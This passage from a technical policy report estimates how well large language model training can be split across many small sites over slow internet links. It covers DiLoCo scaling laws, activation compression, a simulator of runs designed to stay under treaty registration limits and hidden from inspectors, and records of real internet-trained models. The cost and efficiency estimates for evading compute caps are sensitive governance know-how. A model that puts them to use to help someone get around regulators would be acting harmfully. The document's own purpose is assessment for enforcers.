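where the width is the number of values that a layer passes on for each token. Take a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and a width of 12,288, split over four sites. If each site has 100 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed, it handles about 150,000 tokens per second. At 16 bits per value, that requires 30 Gbps.

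The formula also explains why larger models suffer less from slow links. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, but the data it sends grows only in proportion to the width. Doubling the width therefore doubles the computing time per byte sent. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, call this the square-cube law, because multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations but the result has only n² numbers to send. They measured the share of time chips spent busy on a 500 Mbps link, with one layer per chip.

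| Width of the model | No added delay | 100 ms delay | 200 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (a small BERT model) | 18% | 3% | 2% |
| 4,096 | 32% | 15% | 10% |
| 12,288 (as in GPT-3) | 82% | 60% | 49% |

These tests used V100 chips, which date from 2017. A faster chip finishes its layers sooner and then waits longer for the network. Ryabinin and colleagues observed this with an ordinary model and activations compressed to 8 bits. A pool of slow T4 chips reached 46% of the speed it would have had on a perfect network, while a pool of faster A100s reached only 32%. A haven with modern chips would lose more than the table indicates unless it gave each site more layers or compressed the activations further.

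SWARM, the system in that paper, also copes with unreliable machines. Several machines hold copies of each stage, and a scheduler sends every mini-batch to the one that has spent the least time working so far, so a machine twice as fast gets twice as many. If a machine fails, the scheduler sends its work to another with the same stage. Machines also move from stages with too little work to stages with too much. In a simulation based on real cases of machines dropping out, this raised throughput from 83% to 96% of the best possible. In a four-week test on 400 cheap cloud chips that the provider could withdraw at any time, a model of a billion weights learned about as well as one trained conventionally.

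### Compressing activations

Compressing activations is riskier than compressing weight updates. A replica can store the unsent part of an update and send it later, but an error in an activation passes directly into the next layer, and errors build up along the pipeline. Activations also contain less redundancy than gradients, as *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) points out. The savings from DiLoCo and related methods therefore do not carry over to a pipeline. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) makes the same point about data-parallel methods in general.

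Ramasinghe and colleagues at the start-up Pluralis Research avoid the errors by constraining the model so that its activations are easy to compress. Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total and passes the total on. Their method, Protocol Models, restricts each layer's result to a small set of directions that all sites know in advance. The running total then consists of a part that lies within those directions and fixed values that the receiving site can look up from the tokens and their positions. The sender transmits only the first part, which is about 40 numbers per token for a model of width 4,096 at 100-fold compression. The receiver can rebuild all 4,096 numbers exactly.

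Nothing is lost in transmission, but the layers are more limited in what they can learn. Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the relevant weights drift towards a few directions even in ordinary training. Their method also lets the permitted directions change slowly during training. They report that models with billions of weights learned as well over 80 Mbps links as over 100 Gbps ones, including one with 8 billion weights split across four regions. Applied to the GPT-3-sized example, the same compression would cut the 30 Gbps to about 300 Mbps, but the experiments do not show that a model of that size would learn as well under the constraint.

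The method has since worked outside controlled conditions. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on machines connected over the internet by volunteers, most of whom used consumer chips. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. The model had seven stages, and copies of the same stage periodically averaged a small fraction of their weights in the background. The final model came close to one trained centrally, but the network processed only 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster. That is better than the roughly twofold slowdown that Long (2024) cited in *Decentralized Training Looms* for a model with 1.3 billion weights at 200 Mbps, although the set-ups differed.

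In tests with a billion-weight model, Avraham and colleagues found that training tolerated tenfold differences in hardware. It got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and it recovered once the system removed the failing machines.

### Federated learning and data that cannot move

Many of these techniques come from federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stays with different owners. McMahan and colleagues at Google described the approach in a 2017 paper, in which each device trains on its own data for a while and a server then averages the resulting models. According to Douillard, Rush and colleagues, federated work in 2019 and 2021 introduced the division into inner and outer optimisers. DiLoCo adapted that structure to language models. The quorum also has a precedent in federated learning, where systems invite more devices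 than they need because some will not respond. McMahan was an adviser on Decoupled DiLoCo.

However, Dong and colleagues explain that federated learning mainly protects privacy, whereas distributed training of language models is a way of getting more computing power. A developer who controls all the data can distribute it at random, so that every replica sees a similar mixture and the replicas drift apart mostly by chance. If a hospital's records and a bank's records must stay where they are, their replicas learn from different material and drift in consistently different directions. Adding inner steps then does more harm. Leaving out slow sites also does more harm, since the model loses their data as well as their computing power, and a rule that favours fast sites biases the model towards the data those sites hold.

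For language models, mild differences between sites' data seem to matter little. In their original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues grouped the training text by topic, so that each replica saw a different kind, and the final model was about as good as when the text was divided at random. The model had 150 million weights and was trained on public web text, so the test was very different from one with private records. Most havens would not face the problem, because they can copy public text to every site before the run. The problem would matter to organisations that wanted to train on their combined private data without showing it to one another.

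### Spreading out reinforcement learning

After pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, developers use reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Spreading out the answer-writing is far easier than spreading out pre-training. A machine that writes answers needs a copy of the model but never has to exchange anything with the other machines. It needs about two bytes of memory per weight instead of ten, and its copy can be slightly out of date because a correct solution from an older version is still a useful example.

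*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which Prime Intellect used this. The company started from QwQ-32B, a published model with 32 billion weights, and trained it further on 285,000 problems in mathematics and programming. One trusted cluster updated the weights, while contributors around the world generated the answers on more than 800 machines, by Epoch AI's count. For each round, they supplied 4,096 answers, 16 to each of 256 problems, using weights at least two rounds old. In an earlier test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, even a delay of four rounds had done no visible harm.

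Nearly all the traffic went out to the contributors. Sending the 62 gigabytes of new weights to every contributor took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 Mbps for each. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, all the contributors together would have sent back only about 160 megabytes of text. In the version of the run with shorter answers, the contributors had the next batch ready about 22 minutes after each broadcast. The cluster also took about 22 minutes to train on a batch, so its chips spent little time idle.

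The contributors did about 4.5 times as much work as the training cluster, so more than four-fifths of the run's computing took place on machines with no fast links between them. The rest still needed a tightly connected cluster. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the contributors' share to grow, since harder problems require more attempts for each useful answer.

The run showed that the system worked, but the model improved only a little. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming benchmark, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on following instructions. QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a central cluster, so the company evidently did not always prefer to scatter the work. Reinforcement learning of this kind needs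 a capable model to start from, but a haven could use one that someone else had published, as Prime Intellect did, and avoid doing the pre-training itself.

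## Estimating the compute lost by splitting a run

Even when the links are fast enough, splitting a run makes the final model worse. A developer can make up for this with more training, so researchers often state the loss as a multiple of compute. A twofold loss means the split run needs twice the compute of a single-site run to reach the same quality. The loss is small with two to eight replicas, and for models of a few billion weights, splitting a run between two replicas causes no measurable loss. For hundreds of replicas, researchers have only extrapolations, and the two best known differ by almost a factor of two.

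### Why replicas that train apart learn less

Because the replicas train on different text, each one soon computes gradients from weights that no other replica has. The average at the end of the round then combines models that have moved in partly conflicting directions. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien et al., 2026) compares this averaging with model merging, in which developers combine several models fine-tuned for different tasks. Merging also works less well with more models or after longer separate training.

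Besides causing drift, adding replicas makes each one's gradient noisier if the total batch stays the same, because each replica sees less text per step. Plain SGD still matches ordinary training if the replicas average after every step, but AdamW does not, because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size. An extreme case is an optimiser that uses only a gradient's sign. If two replicas have gradients of +3 and −1 for some weight, ordinary training would average them to +1 and move the weight. Two replicas acting separately would take equal steps in opposite directions, so averaging them would leave the weight where it was.

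Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, isolated this effect by averaging the replicas after every step, so that they had no time to drift apart. Splitting a model of 178 million weights into 64 replicas raised its final loss from 2.880 to 3.157. With 30 steps between averages, the loss was 3.208. The two tests used different outer optimisers, so the comparison is rough, but most of the increase evidently came from the number of replicas rather than the time between averages. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) reports a compatible result for a simplified mathematical model, in which several replicas add more noise than one with the same total batch.

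Nobody has fully explained why splitting a run loses less compute when the model is larger. Rahman suggests that replicas follow more similar paths when the model has more weights. Batch size may also contribute, since larger models train best with larger batches, which give each replica more text per step.

### The DiLoCo scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size or its training compute. Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google derived such laws for DiLoCo in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, by ordinary data parallelism and by DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight replicas. They set H to 30, trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, and split the total batch equally among the replicas. They searched for the best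 learning rates and batch size for every combination of model size and training method, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the differences. They then used the resulting formulas to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion weights.

The table shows how much higher DiLoCo's loss was than that of ordinary training. The last column converts the result for eight replicas into compute.

| Weights | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Compute lost with 8 replicas |
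|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2-fold |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% | 1.6-fold |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4-fold |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25-fold |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested | – |

The conversion uses the law that Charles and colleagues found for ordinary training, in which loss is proportional to N^−0.0953 for a model with N weights. The amount of training text grows in proportion to N, so compute grows as N² and loss falls as compute^−0.048. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10%. A loss 1% higher is equivalent to wasting about a fifth of the compute, so small percentages in the table matter.

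Two replicas can beat ordinary training because DiLoCo's outer optimiser improves training by itself. At 2.4 billion weights, DiLoCo with a single replica, which saves no communication, reached a loss of 2.317, against 2.326 for ordinary training. That improvement roughly offsets the increase in loss from using two replicas, but not from using four or eight.

The gap may also stop shrinking as models grow. With four replicas, it was 0.26% at 2.4 billion weights, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. The fitted formulas had implied that four replicas would slightly outperform ordinary training at 10 billion. The difference is small, but estimates for models of 100 billion weights or more often assume that the gap keeps shrinking.

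Charles and colleagues also varied H up to 300 and found that larger models tolerated infrequent synchronisation better. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* found the opposite when raising H from 100 to 1,000, which did little harm at 160 million weights but noticeable harm at 600 million and 1.5 billion. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the second study tested longer intervals and trained its smallest model on a different text collection. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume that a very large model can go a thousand steps without synchronising.

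### From operations to useful compute

Rahman combined results like these into a simulator of a run that hides from inspectors. Each site has no more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed, the registration threshold in the MIRI treaty draft, and a consumer connection of 100 Mbps. The model first asks how much compute a single site would need to match the run:

C_local = C_throughput × η, where η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act.

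It then adjusts for a model that is the wrong size for its training:

C_quality = C_local × χ.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values in the simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| C_throughput | Operations spent on training, equal to 6 × weights × tokens | – |
| C_local | Local-equivalent compute | – |
| η_H | Share left after the penalty for many inner steps | About 0.90 to 0.98 |
| η_comp | Share left after compressing the updates | 0.99 |
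| η_rep | Share left after averaging many replicas | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| η_act | Share left after compressing activations | 1 if every site holds the whole model |
| χ | Share left after the penalty for the wrong model size | 0.21 to 0.98 |
| C_quality | Quality-adjusted compute | – |

The penalty for H inner steps is η_H = 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where α falls as the model grows. For a model with 250 billion weights, α is about 0.05, so H = 50 leaves 91% of the compute. The value for compression, 0.99, comes from Covenant-72B, where compression made updates about 150 times smaller. Replica divergence is the largest part of the total penalty in most runs.

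Activation compression matters only when several sites share one copy of the model, and its effect is the hardest to estimate. With eight pipeline stages, pessimistic assumptions give an η_act of about 0.56 and cut the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-site run to half of Rahman's best guess. But Ramasinghe and colleagues reported no loss from their compression method, though in much smaller models.

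The last factor, χ, concerns overtraining. For a given amount of compute, the lowest loss comes from balancing the size of the model against the amount of text. DeepMind researchers calculated this balance in 2022 for a model called Chinchilla, at roughly 20 tokens per weight. Small sites have too little memory for a large model, so if many of them train for a long time, they train a small model on far more text than this ratio. A larger model would have reached the same loss with less compute.

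### One run worked through

One of the simulated runs uses 625 small sites to match the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024. Each site holds a full copy of a model with 250 billion weights, and the copies synchronise every 19 steps.

1. The chips perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which means pushing some 166 trillion tokens through the model.
2. The penalty for inner steps leaves 1 − 0.05 × log₁₀(19) = 0.94, compression leaves 0.99, and η_act is 1.
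3. Rahman gives a total efficiency, η, of 0.152. Dividing out the other factors leaves about 0.16 for η_rep.
4. Local-equivalent compute is 2.5 × 10²⁶ × 0.152 = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as Meta used.
5. The model has read 26 times more text than the ideal for its size, so χ is 0.32.
6. Quality-adjusted compute is 3.8 × 10²⁵ × 0.32 = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

About 5% of the original operations remain after both sets of penalties. This estimate may be too low, because the penalties partly overlap. The overtraining ratio of 26 counts every token the chips process, including the large majority that η already treats as having no benefit. If losing that compute is equivalent to not training on those tokens, the model has effectively trained on about 25 trillion tokens. The overtraining ratio would then be 4, and the run would be equivalent to closer to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

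### Two extrapolations to hundreds of sites

Epoch AI made a much simpler estimate from the same scaling laws. It estimated a 1.5-fold loss in going from one node to eight and extended this "naively" to about sixfold at 10,000 nodes. This implies a loss of R^0.195 for R replicas, so each doubling of R raises the loss by 14%. For 625 replicas, this gives a loss of about 3.5-fold, compared with the 6.6-fold loss implied by Rahman's efficiency of 0.152.

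Inner steps and compression explain little of the gap. Without them, Rahman's loss is still about 6.1-fold, or 21% for each doubling of replicas. The difference between 14% and 21% becomes large because it compounds over the more than nine doublings needed to reach 625 replicas. Rahman describes the extrapolations as typically pessimistic, and they are already pessimistic with few replicas. For seven sites and a model of 160 billion weights, the simulator gives a 1.7-fold loss. Charles and colleagues measured losses equivalent to only 1.25-fold with eight replicas and a model about 65 times smaller, although a smaller model should lose more.

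At larger scale the order reverses. Rahman's biggest run has 2,353 replicas, each spread over two sites. Its efficiency is 0.39, a 2.5-fold loss, whereas Epoch AI's rule gives a loss of about 4.5-fold. The replicas synchronise every three steps, and across Rahman's results, adding replicas reduces efficiency far less when H is low. Epoch AI's rule does not include H. The experiments by Belilovsky and colleagues suggest that such frequent synchronisation helps less than Rahman assumes, since 64 replicas did nearly as badly when they averaged after every step.

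Researchers have since tested far more replicas than either estimate could draw on, though only with small models. Horoi and colleagues trained a model of 512 million weights with standard DiLoCo and got these final losses:

| Replicas | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.633 |
| 8 | 2.675 |
| 16 | 2.706 |
| 32 | 2.767 |
| 64 | 2.863 |

An ordinary model of 178 million weights, trained with about an eighth of the compute, reached a loss of 2.881. Splitting the larger model into 64 replicas therefore wasted roughly six-sevenths of its compute, a sevenfold penalty. Epoch AI's rule predicts a 2.3-fold penalty for 64 replicas, and Rahman's rate of 21% per doubling predicts 3.2-fold. Each doubling of the replica count also did more damage than the one before, so a constant rate per doubling underestimates the penalty at high counts. *LACCO* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model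 of 134 million weights, whose loss rose by 0.020 between two and four replicas and by 0.114 between eight and 16.

These results probably overstate how much splitting a run would hurt a very large model. With 64 replicas, the increase in loss shrank from 10.9% to 8.7% as the model grew from 178 to 512 million weights. The batches were also small, leaving each of the 64 replicas about 33,000 tokens per step. A batch as large as DeepSeek-V3's would give 625 replicas about 100,000 tokens each.

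Better methods reduce the loss further. Horoi and colleagues found that a few strong directions dominate the averaged update, so their method, IsoLoCo, evens out the strength of the directions before applying the update. At 178 million weights and 128 replicas, it cut the increase in loss from 16.5% to 9.7%. In the 64-replica test above, it lowered the loss from 2.863 to 2.716, which reduces the waste of compute from sevenfold to twofold.

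Belilovsky and colleagues changed the inner optimiser instead. With AdamW, the noise in the replicas' updates is concentrated in a few directions in which small errors raise the loss sharply. An optimiser called SPlus spreads the noise more evenly. With 96 replicas of a 512-million-weight model, SPlus's loss was 2.1% above its single-site result, whereas AdamW's was 12% above its own. Compared with the best single-site optimiser in the study, SPlus with 96 replicas reduced effective compute by a factor of about 2.4, almost exactly what Epoch AI's rule gives.

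For several hundred replicas of a large model, 3.5-fold to 6.6-fold is therefore a reasonable working range, though the actual loss could fall outside it. The standard method might do worse than Rahman expects. An enforcer should still plan for 3.5-fold or less, because both improvements appeared after Rahman's paper and a developer could adopt them without buying hardware.

### What the runs would cost and be worth

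Rahman estimated the cheapest hardware that could train a model past several legal compute thresholds while keeping every site below the draft treaty's registration limit. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency duties above 10²⁶.

| Local-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Sites | η | χ | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
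|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

The costs cover chips, servers and cluster equipment, but not electricity or staff. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the distributed run costs about three times as much as a single-site run would, and slower links raise the cost further. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP multiplies the cost by more than 120. The efficiency factors account for little of that increase. A site in the largest run completes only about a fifteenth as much work as a site in the 34-site run, although its chips are equally fast. The chips presumably spend most of their time waiting for activations, because each pair of sites shares one model over a slow connection.

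Rahman concludes that distributed training can pass every existing or proposed threshold and produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The first claim follows from the table, but the second depends on whether compute is measured before or after the overtraining penalty. Before the penalty, the largest run exceeds the 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, released in 2025. After the penalty, the run is worth 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which equals the estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, and is less than a third of the estimate for GPT-5.

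That gap is narrower than it appears, partly because the estimate for GPT-5 includes no overtraining penalty, and developers often overtrain on purpose to get smaller models that are cheaper to run. Rahman therefore calls the quality-adjusted figure too pessimistic when overtraining is modest, but this run is overtrained 51-fold. If the two penalties overlap as they seem to in the 625-site case, the largest run would be worth about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still little more than half of GPT-5's total. Better training methods would also make the resulting model stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023, although leading developers would have those methods too.

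Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the compute behind frontier models was growing fivefold a year. It then considered a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP frontier-scale, and Rahman's largest run is equivalent to less than a hundredth of that. The claim about matching the frontier fails on the paper's own quality-adjusted figure, but a treaty capping training at 10²⁴ FLOP would still have a serious problem, because the same run is equivalent to about 20 times the cap, and even the $31 million run is equivalent to six times the cap.

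### How far the estimates can be trusted

Rahman based the efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 replicas. The simulated runs extrapolate them by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in replica count. The law behind χ comes from models trained with no more than 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Rahman considers the conclusion that distributed runs can cross the thresholds robust, but says the exact values are very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP and the quality-adjusted figures could be too high or too low.

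One measurement on a much larger model is a reason not to assume that size makes the penalty from splitting and compression negligible. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a training framework that combines DiLoCo with compressed updates and overlapping communication. It reports a loss of 4.20 for a model of 107 billion weights, against 3.90 for ordinary training. Without compression the loss was 4.02, so compression accounted for more than half of the gap, whereas Rahman assigns it a penalty of only 1%. The training was evidently very short, since even the 35-million-weight model of Charles and colleagues reached a lower loss, and the gap might have narrowed with more training.

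The supply of text is probably a bigger obstacle than Rahman allows. The simulator assumes unlimited high-quality text. The paper says the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens, but its own figures imply that the 10²⁶ run would process about 235 trillion, 16 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. A developer without that much text would have to repeat it, and a model learns less from each repetition. The $1.6 million run would need only about 3 trillion tokens, so a shortage of text would not prevent a breach of the treaty's limit.

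The runs also last up to 740 days. This limit reflects the idea that a very long run is pointless if someone who starts later, with better chips and methods and more money, can finish first. The longest sensible run is

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow hardware progress to 6% a year, software progress to 50% and spending growth to 3%, which gives about two years. Finishing in six months would take at least four times as much hardware for the same compute, and the extra replicas would lower the efficiency. A slower run needs fewer sites but gives inspectors and informers more time to discover it.

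Most of the loss in Rahman's scenario comes from keeping every site below 16 H100-equivalents, which forces the developer to use many replicas and small models. A government that hosts banned training openly has no reason to accept that limit. If it can build two to eight large sites, the measurements by Charles and colleagues are a better guide than either extrapolation. They indicate a loss of a quarter or less of the compute for models of a few billion weights. Such sites could also hold a model of the right size, which would remove the overtraining penalty.

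## Checking the estimates against runs that have been carried out

Companies and volunteer networks have shown that training works over ordinary internet links. Their runs provide much less evidence about how much compute is wasted by splitting a run, because nobody has published a large model trained twice, once at one site and once across many. The largest internet run on record used about half the compute at which the draft treaty's ban begins, and roughly a thousandth of what the largest models of 2025 used. Most of that gap is due to volunteers having few chips, and a haven may have many more.

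### The main runs

The table compares six runs. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first. Lidin and colleagues trained and described the third, and tested the first three models on the same benchmarks. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Sites | Links between sites | Method | Quality against single-site models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
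| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14, on three continents | 0.5–4 Gbps | DiLoCo, H = 100, 8-bit values | Somewhat below Llama 2 7B |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – | Internet | DeMo | Far below Llama 2 7B |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2025–26) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 at a time | Stated as 0.5 Gbps down, 0.11 Gbps up | SparseLoCo, H = 30 | About level with K2, a 65-billion-weight model |
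| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 12 billion | – | – | Four US regions | 2–5 Gbps | Decoupled DiLoCo | – |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 340 billion | – | – | Two, 1,000 km apart | – | Ordinary training | Should be equal |
| Llama 4 (Meta, 2025) | – | – | – | Several buildings | A third to an eighth of the bandwidth inside a building | Ordinary training | Should be equal |

The first four runs saved bandwidth by sending less data. Nvidia and Meta used ordinary training, which exchanges data at every step, and relied on much faster links. An enforcer should consider the two groups separately, because only the first shows what a haven could do without good networking equipment.

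### INTELLECT-1

Thirty providers in five countries lent this run machines with eight H100 chips each. At most 14 machines, or 112 chips, worked at once. Each machine held a full copy of the model and trained alone for about 38 minutes before they all exchanged updates.

At 8 bits per weight, each update was 80 billion bits, for which the bandwidth formula gives a minimum of 35 Mbps. A seven-minute exchange among all 14 machines implies a speed of about 350 Mbps. This is ten times the minimum because the machines passed their updates round a ring, which nearly doubles the traffic, and stopped training while they did so. The chips were busy 83% of the time when the machines were on three continents and 96% when all were in the United States.

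Simulations leave out some of the problems with ordinary internet links. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a fast connection could suddenly slow down for no apparent reason, which held up the whole ring. They wrote a program that kept measuring every link and rearranged the ring to avoid the slowest ones. A new machine needed 30 to 60 minutes to copy the model. The team tried letting the other machines carry on meanwhile, but this caused small jumps in the loss, so they paused the run instead.

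INTELLECT-1 was slightly weaker than its compute would suggest. Meta's Llama 2 7B, released a year earlier, used about 1.4 times as much compute and did better on all seven benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues ran. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about as highly as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventional model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute. Neither comparison isolates the effect of splitting the run, because the models were trained on different text. The nearest controlled test is the larger OpenDiLoCo experiment by Jaghouar and colleagues. Under the scaling law for ordinary training, the gap they measured at H = 125 is equivalent to training with 1.2 times less compute.

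### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI used eight times as much compute as Prime Intellect did. The run started on 12 September 2025, according to the team's account in Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, and the results came out the following March. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join without permission and earn cryptocurrency for useful work. At least 70 participants joined, and an average of 16.9 contributed to each round.

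Paying strangers for updates invites cheating, so a checking program, Gauntlet, scored each update. It tested whether the update lowered the model's error on a small sample of text, and whether the update improved the model more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. An update that failed the second test had probably been copied from someone else. The system also scaled every update to a typical size so that no participant could dominate the average. A state running its own machines would not need these safeguards, but a loose network of smugglers might.

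The team had to intervene during the run. Participation fell below what the schedule assumed, so they held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps so that the model would train on enough text. Progress stalled around step 110,000, and they reduced the size of the outer updates by about a third.

Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the machines spent 94.5% of the time computing. They also assume that no participant downloaded faster than 500 Mbps or uploaded faster than 110 Mbps, but at those speeds the updates would have taken much longer than 70 seconds to exchange. A compressed update was about 16 billion bits, and each of the 20 participants had to download the other 19, or about 300 billion bits, which takes ten minutes at 500 Mbps. With the upload included, the machines would have computed only about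 62% of the time. Communicating in 70 seconds would need a download speed above 4 Gbps. The stated limits would roughly allow this if they were really in megabytes per second, or if they applied to each chip rather than each machine.

Rahman treats the 94.5% figure as confirmation that a run of this size can keep its chips busy on slow links. The method surely works at 500 Mbps, but the chips would wait much longer than that figure implies unless the participants exchange updates more efficiently or keep training during the transfer.

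The 94.5% figure also does not measure how fast the chips worked. The batch sizes in the paper imply that, while training, 20 participants with eight chips each performed about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, roughly a quarter of the chips' rated speed. INTELLECT-1 reached 36 to 41% of rated speed.

### What the benchmarks can and cannot show

The scores below come from the tests by Lidin and colleagues. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions with four options, so guessing scores 25%. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage. The FLOP figures are 6 × weights × tokens.

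| Model | Trained | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | On one cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 | 71.3 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 | 69.6 |
| K2 | On one cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | On one cluster | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 76.2 | 61.3 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 | 57.7 |
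| Consilience | Over the internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 | 49.0 |

Covenant-72B matched K2 with slightly less compute, even though Epoch AI's rule predicts a 1.7-fold loss from splitting a run across 17 replicas. That loss would make the run worth 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of K2's total. Better training data could easily make up a difference of that size. Covenant-72B was trained on a newer, carefully filtered collection of web text, and its training finished on a selection rich in instructions, code and mathematics. Lidin and colleagues themselves attribute the differences between the models mainly to data and training recipes.

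The run is therefore compatible with both a 1.7-fold loss and no loss. Rahman cites it as validation of the simulator at this scale, but the run supports the assumptions about compression and chip use more than it supports the much larger penalty for averaging many replicas.

Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and still scored no better than guessing on MMLU. The comparison is harsh, because some of Consilience's training text was program code or in languages other than English, which MMLU barely measures. Even so, its developers kept a very large run going over the internet without getting a good general model from it, which is a reason not to judge a run by its size.

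According to the newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026), people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. Training it would have been legal under the MIRI draft, which allows training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP as long as inspectors can monitor it. But the machines would have needed registering, because each had eight B200s, equal to about 18 H100s, and the draft's limit is 16. The eight-H100 machines used for INTELLECT-1 would have been well under the limit.

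### Internet runs since spring 2026

In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* reported that the network behind Covenant-72B planned to start training a trillion-parameter model in May. The model that the network published that summer had only 8.6 billion parameters, and its makers did not train it in one synchronised run.

Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the contest that produced the model, which the network held from 2 June to 10 August 2026. Each contestant took the current best model, trained it further in any way they liked and submitted the result. If the new version was clearly better at predicting a test set of text, it replaced the current best model. Of the 2,163 challenges, 203 succeeded.

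The final model scored 75.3 on MMLU, against 67.1 for Covenant-72B, and also had a higher average over 11 benchmarks. These scores are not evidence of a larger run, because the model's makers do not state the total compute, name the training text or say whether it contained any of the test questions. Contestants could also train on answers written by stronger models.

A relay like this needs almost no bandwidth, because contestants pass on only a finished model of about 17 gigabytes. But it is a poor way to combine the computing power of many sites, because contestants who start from the same model cannot add their improvements together, and nine out of ten challenges failed. A haven with many small sites would do better with DiLoCo.

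The Agora run, which split a model between volunteers' machines, also had 8.6 billion weights, so Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest synchronised training run over the public internet.

### Runs that used much faster links

Nvidia tested ordinary training across two data centres, in Chicago and in Ashburn, Virginia. It first trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then split the same number of chips between the two sites. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel from one site to the other and back. The split run kept more than 96% of the single-site speed, with chips running at 49% of their rated speed instead of 51%.

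Each data centre first added up its own chips' gradients, so only one combined copy had to cross the long link. The software also broke this copy into pieces and sent them while the chips continued computing. None of this changes the calculation, so the model should be as good as one trained on a single site.

Nvidia does not give the speed of the link, but it must have been high. The gradient of a model this size takes up 5.4 trillion bits at 16 bits per weight. If each step covered ten million tokens and the chips were H100s, a step lasted about 14 seconds, so the link carried around 400 Gbps in each direction. That is about 80 times the speed of the fastest link in Google DeepMind's run across four regions.

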